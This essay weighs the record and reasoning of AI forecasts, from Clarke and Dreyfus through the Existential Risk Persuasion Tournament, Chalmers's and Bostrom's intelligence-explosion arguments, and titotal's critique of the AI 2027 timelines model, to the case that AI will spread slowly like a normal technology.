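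| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 13 | 41 | 24% |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's and Clarke's records were respectable, and for predictions made decades ahead they probably are. But the writers rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident. A success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were, since anyone can get a perfect score by predicting only what is almost certain to happen.

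A forecaster's record also depends on who grades it. Kurzweil counted 86 per cent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers who graded the predictions for Armstrong judged them true or weakly true only 42 per cent of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of its five case studies.

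Muehlhauser reviewed the wider evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found that we can learn surprisingly little from it. Most old forecasts are too vague to grade, few include probabilities, and we often don't know how seriously forecasters took the exercise. The available success rates for bold predictions about the distant future, roughly a quarter to a half, are therefore only a loose guide. They suggest that a reader should usually be less sure than a confident futurist, but shouldn't assume that the futurist is wrong.

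### Doubters who were wrong

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke collected doubters' mistakes and divided them into "failures of nerve" and "failures of imagination". A failure of nerve happens when someone has all the necessary facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. A failure of imagination happens when nobody has yet discovered the crucial fact, and the doubter doesn't allow for the possibility that someone will.

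Newcomb was Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve. He argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical vehicle for flying long distances. His reasons weren't foolish. An aircraft's weight grows faster than its wing area if engineers enlarge it without changing its shape, so he thought large machines would be too heavy. He also worried that a pilot who slowed down to land would fall. Newcomb underestimated how much engineers could improve engines and wings, and how well pilots could learn to land at speed.

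The people building aeroplanes could be just as pessimistic. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, so his estimate was wrong by a factor of 25. Working on a technology doesn't guarantee a good estimate of when it will arrive.

Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what stars are made of. Within a few decades, scientists were identifying chemical elements in stars from their light. Comte was right that nobody could visit a star to take a sample, but he hadn't imagined that anyone could study its chemistry from Earth.

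Clarke's distinction is useful but easiest to apply in hindsight. We can accuse Newcomb of lacking nerve because we now know the facts known in 1903 were enough for powered flight. Someone who says today that language models can't lead to AGI may lack nerve, or may have correctly noticed that an essential discovery is missing.

Newcomb and Comte wrongly denied that something was practical or possible, while Simon and Minsky were wrong about when something would happen. A sceptic could learn from both histories and, without contradiction, give AGI a substantial chance of arriving eventually while doubting any early date for it.

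The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, has a more complicated record. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he observed that chess programs were so weak that a ten-year-old had beaten one. Two years later, the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. AI researchers enjoyed his defeat, but he had described the programs of the time and hadn't claimed that no computer would ever beat an amateur.

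Dreyfus argued more broadly that strong chess players notice the promising part of the board, while programs searched through possible moves, whose number grows explosively as they look further ahead. He was right about how people play, but wrong if he thought a computer that relied on search could not become champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

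Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind after reading the 1965 report. He judged Dreyfus largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that Dreyfus had carelessly written that a "digital computer" could not do certain things when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. People who read only those sentences thought he was denying that any digital computer could ever do them.

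Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had expressed a similar doubt more carefully in 1961. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. Modern neural networks are somewhat like this, although they run on conventional chips. In 1963 he added that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. He was right to doubt quick success, and he didn't rule out the approach that eventually worked.

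Armstrong and colleagues include both Dreyfus and the 1956 Dartmouth workshop among their case studies, and Dreyfus has the better record. The workshop's organisers had hoped that ten people could make significant advances in a single summer on problems such as language and abstraction. But a computer scientist in 1965 had few signs that Dreyfus would do so well. *AI prediction case study 2* points out that outsiders who criticise a technical field are usually wrong and that there were many reasons to reject Dreyfus's paper, but concludes that the scientists should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct.

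### Forecasts of recent progress

Forecasts from the past ten years are easier to grade because more of them had definite questions and dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' predictions from a 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023. The researchers were too cautious about some language tasks. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They were too optimistic about other tasks. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people in 2021, but it had done neither by 2023.

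Researchers had therefore misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines, rather than simply overestimating or underestimating progress. That is a problem for any forecast of AGI, because AGI requires machines to do the hardest tasks as well as the easiest.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly in the risks under discussion. They made individual forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. In 2025 the institute graded the questions that had come due, including four about AI. Three were about AI's performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned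 to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. But the same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they were far from independent. The tournament also ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Across all the graded questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars may be less useful for AI, where the recent rate of change differs so much from the long-run average.

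People who followed AI closely did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. Forecasters expected 60 per cent on a test of computer use, and the result was 72.6. They were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62 per cent and AI scored 82. All three forecasts were too low, though the errors were modest.

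In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the forecasting records of several groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He was also on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he could grade his own forecasts along with those of other experts, superforecasters and the public.

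Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, people would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
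| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the scores. If the underlying progress is exponential, he argues, going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is as big an improvement as going from 10 to 20. Shannon had warned in 1963 that forecasters extend straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially.

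Todd's review probably exaggerates how consistently people underestimated AI, because he wrote it in October 2026, when forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd expected the leading AI companies to have revenue of $225 billion a year by December, and he concedes that this may prove too optimistic. The bias is larger for later dates. We already know that 97 per cent on FrontierMath was too cautious a forecast for 2030, but we won't know for years which forecasts for 2030 were too high.

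Misses this large are still hard to explain by timing alone. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest reported miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

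Todd says nobody has formally validated the proof yet and that doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute won't award a prize until at least two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians generally accept the solution. TNW reports that in October OpenAI published 722 papers from the same model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but the company said the rest could contain errors.

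It is therefore too early to say that the researchers' forecast missed by 28 years. The survey's example was a Millennium problem, but another long-standing problem of similar importance might also count, so the forecast could still be wrong even if mathematicians find a mistake in the Navier–Stokes proof. If every major claim turns out to be wrong, the researchers will have been right to expect a longer wait.

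A median of 2054 means the researchers gave about even odds of a solution before then, so a solution in 2026 doesn't prove their forecast was bad. We would need to know what probability they gave to the first two years. Todd himself had given a 7 per cent chance of a solution by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

Some sceptics went further than the researchers. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

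### What doubters got right

Doubters have done better at predicting what AI would change outside laboratories. Hanania can still point out that AI hasn't yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. But most forecasters expected this too, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. So the result gives sceptics little advantage over forecasters like him.

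Other economic figures favoured the optimists. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue can grow rapidly from a small base without changing national statistics, so doubters could be right about GDP but wrong about how many people would pay for AI.

Radiology is probably the doubters' best-known success. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better at the job within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes that the number of radiologists in the United States has since grown and that the profession is short of staff. In 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of scans.

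Hinton's advice about training was bad even if we accept that narrower forecast. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. And hospitals can order more scans as each one becomes quicker to read. Hinton inferred how many people a hospital would employ from what a system could do in a test, and he needed a separate argument for that step.

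Self-driving cars arrived late as well. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, wouldn't need a licence. This was more a goal than a forecast, but it encouraged people to expect the cars by about 2020. By then, driverless rides were available only in parts of Phoenix.

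The roboticist Rodney Brooks was sceptical of such promises, and on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that others could check. He has graded them every New Year's Day since. For most, he named a year and said either that he expected something by then or that he didn't expect it before then. He said a few things wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

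His predictions have held up well compared with the boldest promises about cars, but at least one was too pessimistic. He thought no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's San Francisco service, which comes close to this, opened to everyone in June 2024, about eight years earlier.

Rodney Brooks publishes dated predictions and reviews them every New Year's Day, which many sceptics avoid doing. But he scores them himself, and if he predicts that something won't happen before 2032, ten annual reviews in which it hasn't happened still amount to only one correct prediction. He also gives no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised he should be when Waymo reaches a milestone earlier than he predicted.

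### Lists of famous mistakes

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks every entry as either "falsified" or "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so a reader can't use it to work out how often forecasters are wrong. Ten mistakes might come from a group that made 12 predictions or from one that made 1,000. Clarke's chapters can't be used to work out how often doubters are wrong either, because he was writing about failed denials and had no reason to include people who had correctly said that an invention would never work.

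We also remember failed denials more than correct ones. Newcomb's denial is still quoted because aeroplanes are everywhere. If someone in 1955 correctly doubted that families would soon commute by personal helicopter, hardly anybody has a reason to quote them now. Hanania is right that many denials about AI have failed, but someone who says AI can't do something and is right for twenty years doesn't make news.

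Lists of forecasts can also misquote people. The Archive attributes to Minsky a 1970 forecast that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. The quotation comes from a Life magazine article, and Minsky denied saying it. The article was unreliable in other ways, such as calling the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser explains that we can't be certain what Minsky thought in 1970, because the earliest evidence he found of Minsky's more cautious view is from 1981. A fair list would mark the quotation as disputed.

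The Archive also gives Hinton's deadline as 2021 and leaves out his remark about ten years. Omissions like this make a forecast look more precise and more foolish than it was. It is safer to judge either side from a complete set of answers to the same questions, as in the 1972 survey or the 2022 tournament.

### What one person's record shows

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel asks how far to trust Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had come to think it virtually certain that AI would kill everyone. Many readers took this estimate seriously because Yudkowsky had probably thought about the danger for longer than anyone else.

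Garfinkel describes several of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding the crucial insights and quickly creating a superintelligence with little computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week.

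Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and about his team both failed, though he had called the date in the team forecast a guess that depended on funding. Nobody can fully judge his debate with Hanson yet, but AI has so far needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently, and that readers shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger more weight than those of other well-informed people.

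Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. The examples are good evidence that Yudkowsky can be badly overconfident about technology, but because they were selected this way, we can't infer from them how often he is, or whether he is worse than other people who make bold predictions.

Yudkowsky's successes need the same caution. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual change, gave it 8 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of about 2, and over the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent by about 7. One such result can't outweigh the failures that Garfinkel lists, and it is very weak evidence about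 whether AI will kill everyone.

People who explore a new subject leave more mistakes for others to find. A cautious researcher who never predicts anything surprising will have a cleaner record than Yudkowsky, but may have missed the danger. Yudkowsky's early interest in AI risk is a good reason to read his arguments, but his record gives much less reason to adopt his estimate of that risk.

Likewise, a reader would trust a sceptic like Marcus a great deal after seeing only how he graded his own predictions for 2025, but hardly at all after seeing only his reaction to Schmidt.

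## How do you test the reasoning behind a forecast?

A sceptic can check a forecaster's argument as well as their record. The conclusion of most arguments about the future depends on one assumption more than the others. We can find it by changing each assumption in turn to another reasonable value and seeing how much the conclusion changes. Then we can ask what evidence supports that assumption. This works for forecasts of both rapid and slow change.

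### Chalmers's argument for a singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a formal argument, so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" meant a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

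1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban, stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

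He expected AI because the brain seems to be a machine that engineers could eventually simulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He expected AI+ because engineers can usually improve whatever method they used to build AI, for example by extending a program's training. Simulating a brain is an exception, since a more exact copy wouldn't be more intelligent.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, because that is the jump from a machine slightly better than the best human designer to one far more capable than any person. This step relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Many critics instead attack the claim that there will be AI at all.

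Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting value. Chalmers himself gives this halving as an example of how the thesis could fail. Even if the gain shrinks by only a tenth each time, from 10 per cent to 9 to 8.1, intelligence levels off at about 2.7 times its starting value.

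A small change in this premise therefore changes the conclusion from superintelligence to a modest improvement, and Chalmers offered little evidence for the premise. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance".

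Thorstad replies that one example can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement, and that this one comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that using the example this way confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they couldn't have designed a computer.

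Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking about design ability throughout, and he offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. But he would still have only one example. His better defence is that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also pointed out that machines with a limited advantage in intelligence could still have a large advantage in speed. That possibility is a good reason to expect great changes from AI+, but not a machine as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice.

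### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of an intelligence explosion with a simple equation:

rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving AI, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that once AI does most of the design work, optimisation power would rise in proportion to the AI's intelligence. How fast AI improves would then depend on how recalcitrance changes.

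| When AI's intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| halves | becomes infinite within a finite time |
| stays the same | is exponential |
| doubles | is the same amount every year |

Bostrom's most explosive scenario assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, halves. To support this, he asked readers to suppose that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant, about the rate he thought hardware and software had achieved.

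Thorstad says this misreads history in two ways. First, chip makers greatly increased their spending on research, so design effort didn't stay constant. Second, the number of transistors on a chip isn't a measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

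Bostrom's other reasons for expecting easy progress are also weaker than they sound. He suggested that an AI could improve quickly by reading a much larger library, but Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, but this only describes how an intelligence explosion could happen and gives no reason to expect one.

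### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold.

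AI research probably follows this pattern too, but progress may not slow down, because AI would also be doing the research. At one doubling every two years, an eighteenfold rise over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose the chip researchers had been programs, so that doubling the chips also doubled the research effort. Each doubling would then have taken 1.14/2, or 57 per cent, as long as the one before, so progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

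In this example, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last. Thorstad is right that Bostrom overlooked the rising effort, but correcting that mistake alone wouldn't rule out an explosion. Thorstad's other point, that more hardware doesn't mean proportionately more intelligence, could rule it out.

A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper makes a similar argument from standard economic models, in which growth can accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns if AI can replace people in most work and businesses can reinvest their earnings in more AI workers. Someone replied that the paper presents diminishing returns as an obstacle that defenders of the singularity need a strong argument to overcome, not as a decisive objection. That seems fair, but someone who objects that "ideas get harder to find" should also say how fast research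 effort will grow.

The most relevant recent evidence is therefore about how much research AI can do. AI's success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks suggest that it has begun to contribute real work, but they don't measure how much faster research is going overall.

### Will bottlenecks stop an intelligence explosion?

The whole of research may speed up much less than its parts. Thorstad gives the example of a program in which nine-tenths of the work can go faster and one-tenth can't. However fast the nine-tenths becomes, the program can never run more than ten times as fast as before. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster:

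overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes nine-tenths of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about nine times faster. Making that nine-tenths a million times faster would speed up the whole only about ten times. Someone who expects AI to become thousands of times more intelligent within months must therefore assume that almost all of the work can be sped up. Building factories, mining materials and generating electricity are obvious candidates for parts that would stay slow.

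This is a strong objection to the largest claims, but it still allows for much faster progress. If research went nine times as fast, the field would make nearly a decade's progress every 13 months. That could be transformative even if progress never followed Bostrom's curve.

Another commenter on the Harris summary doubts that the slow steps would stay slow. If researchers run short of data, they can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. If they run short of new algorithms, they can train larger systems. But this works only where one resource can replace another. An algorithm can't, for example, shorten a safety trial that has to observe patients for five years.

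OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. Its agents did much worse at some tasks than at others, so parts of AI research still depend heavily on people. But the agents' overall success rate was rising quickly. We need to know whether they are also getting better at the hardest tasks, because those tasks will limit overall progress.

Thorstad also argues that growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the limit. Physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, but possibly only after machines had become far more intelligent than people.

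### Exponential hardware, linear gains

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. In each field, researchers used exponentially more computing power over time, but each doubling raised performance by roughly the same amount.

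How bad this looks depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent, another reasonable measure of skill, therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers had anticipated this difficulty and conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is probably another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

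Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially, and said nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is an obvious candidate. It has doubled repeatedly since 2019 and measures something people care about, namely how much skilled work an AI can do.

This considerably weakens Thorstad's claim that gains are linear across almost any measure. But it doesn't prove the proportionality thesis, because an AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI. The time horizon also grew while companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computing power. If they can't keep doing that, it may grow more slowly.

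Thorstad's objections show that defenders of the strongest singularity hypothesis need evidence about how research effort, bottlenecks and returns will behave over many generations of machines, and Chalmers and Bostrom supplied very little. The objections don't rule out very fast progress, and Thorstad doesn't claim that they do.

### How the *AI 2027* model works

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 with a computer model intended to provide this kind of evidence. The model was built to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

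The simpler of the team's two methods extends METR's time horizon into the future. It begins with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, roughly what the best model had in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, which was ten years of work for Eli Lifland and six weeks for his colleague Nikola Jurkovic. They also chose how fast the horizon would grow, and added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. They then shortened the wait because they expected AI to help with the research. The program repeated the calculation many times with different values to produce a range of dates.

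*AI 2027* was widely read, and many people thought its model simply extended measured trends. A physicist who writes as titotal read the code and disagreed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The most important criticism is of the shape of the growth curve.

In about 40 per cent of the runs, the horizon grew exponentially before any allowance for AI's help with research, which means that every doubling took equally long. In another 40 per cent or so, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. That sounds like a small difference. But if the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on, and the total is

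4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon passes every threshold within that time, however short it was at the start. The model's central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which gives 45 months instead of 40.

The next table shows how many months it takes to reach Lifland's threshold of ten years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year. In every case, the first doubling takes 4 months. The table leaves out any speedup from AI helping with research.

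| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less | Each takes 10% less | Each takes 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 65 | 45 | 33 | 19 |
| 15 seconds | 89 | 54 | 36 | 20 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 208 | 74 | 40 | 20 |

Under the 10 per cent rule, a useless AI that could work for only 15 nanoseconds would reach the forecast result just seven months later than one that could work for 15 minutes. Changing the 10 per cent to zero delays the result by 32 months. The assumed curve therefore affects the forecast far more than the starting measurement does, but the original model used a fixed 10 per cent rather than a range of values.

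According to titotal, a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation. The most common arrival date (the mode) was still around the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, more than eight years later. Presumably, the runs with the accelerating curve barely changed, while the others gave much later dates. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to describe the most likely timeline, but that people could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

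A curve that reaches infinity may still be a good approximation for a few years, and the team used it only until the horizon reached the chosen threshold. But such curves can fit the past very well and still predict the future badly. One famous model of world population, published in 1960, fitted the accelerating growth of the time and reached infinity in 2026. There are now roughly eight billion people, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

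### What supports the accelerating curve?

We can't tell from past data which curve is right. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal could defend six curves with plausible stories, and their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

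Later measurements haven't done much to show which curve fits better either. METR later measured a horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the accelerating curve takes 14 months to reach that horizon from 15 minutes, and constant doubling takes 16. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, and METR has changed its set of tasks since the model came out.

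The choice of curve therefore depends on other arguments. The team noted that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019. But the figures might equally reflect a single change to a faster constant rate, or a temporary burst of progress. The team also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

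The team also suggested that long tasks are more alike than short ones, so someone who can manage a week-long project may need few new skills for a year-long one. Titotal doubted this because an amateur can complete many week-long projects by following tutorials, while year-long projects usually need an experienced professional. AI also has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Neither side had measured how much harder the longer tasks are.

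*The practical value of flawed models* also describes trying the code before reading the critique and setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

The team's preferred, more complicated method had a similar problem. It began by estimating when AI would score 1.5, about as well as the best human, on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench. The team fitted a curve to AI's scores, assuming that they would eventually level off at 2.0, and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5. If scores levelled off at 1.4, AI would never reach the target. Testing an assumption is useful only if we try values that could change the answer. The simulation also didn't use the fitted curve. The forecasters chose the dates for this stage themselves, though Lifland said that the curve informed their choice.

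### What the *AI 2027* team conceded

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the criticisms. The most serious error was in the estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research. Titotal ran the calculation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated a gain of only 3 to 30 per cent from AI tools. Correcting this error alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

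All the corrections, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The team paid each critic $500 and acknowledged that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent the model's typical results.

They kept the accelerating curve. Lifland now thinks he should have given it a higher probability than his original 45 per cent. His main argument is that an AI better than people at everything could complete any task a person can, however long, and so would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so for such an AI to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

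This argument is sound if we define a task's length by how long it takes a person, as METR does. Lifland uses an infinite horizon to mean only that no human task would be too long for the AI. Titotal found the idea absurd because no AI could do a task that would take a person forever, but Lifland doesn't claim that one could. The argument doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. The horizon could double at a constant rate until 2035 and only then accelerate sharply. And someone who doubts that AI will ever surpass people at everything has no reason to accept the argument's premise.

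In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the critique but thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. The AI Futures Project adds that METR's trend is noisy and combines three different sets of tasks. A forecaster may depart from a trend like that for a good reason, but readers then need to know that the date comes largely from the forecaster's judgment. The original presentation of the AI 2027 forecasts didn't make this clear enough.

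Titotal's critique doesn't show that superhuman coders are far away, and titotal declined to offer another date. Someone who expected them by 2027 only because of the original model should mostly return to what they thought before reading it. If they had other reasons, they should keep whatever confidence those reasons support.

### Can a powerful technology spread slowly?

A superhuman coder would not immediately transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the transformation will take decades even if AI keeps improving quickly. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but through people and institutions that took time to adjust.

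Their essay separates inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each has its own obstacles. A company can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it may have to test it, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to adopt new technology. The essay describes a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate to its developer, but when independent researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. The program based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted.

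Narayanan and Kapoor use the electric factory as their historical example. Early owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and trained people to run it. If AI is similar, a firm will gain much less from buying access to a chatbot than from redesigning its work, which takes much longer.

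They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they cite an estimate that it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Todd's figure for the end of 2025, 5.7 per cent of work tasks, is still small.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that people and organisations will keep setting the pace, however capable AI becomes. Suppose a hospital needs two years to develop an AI tool, three to test it on patients and five to change how staff work. An AI that did all the development in an afternoon would shorten the ten years to eight. This is the bottleneck argument again, and answering it requires explaining how AI would shorten the other eight years.

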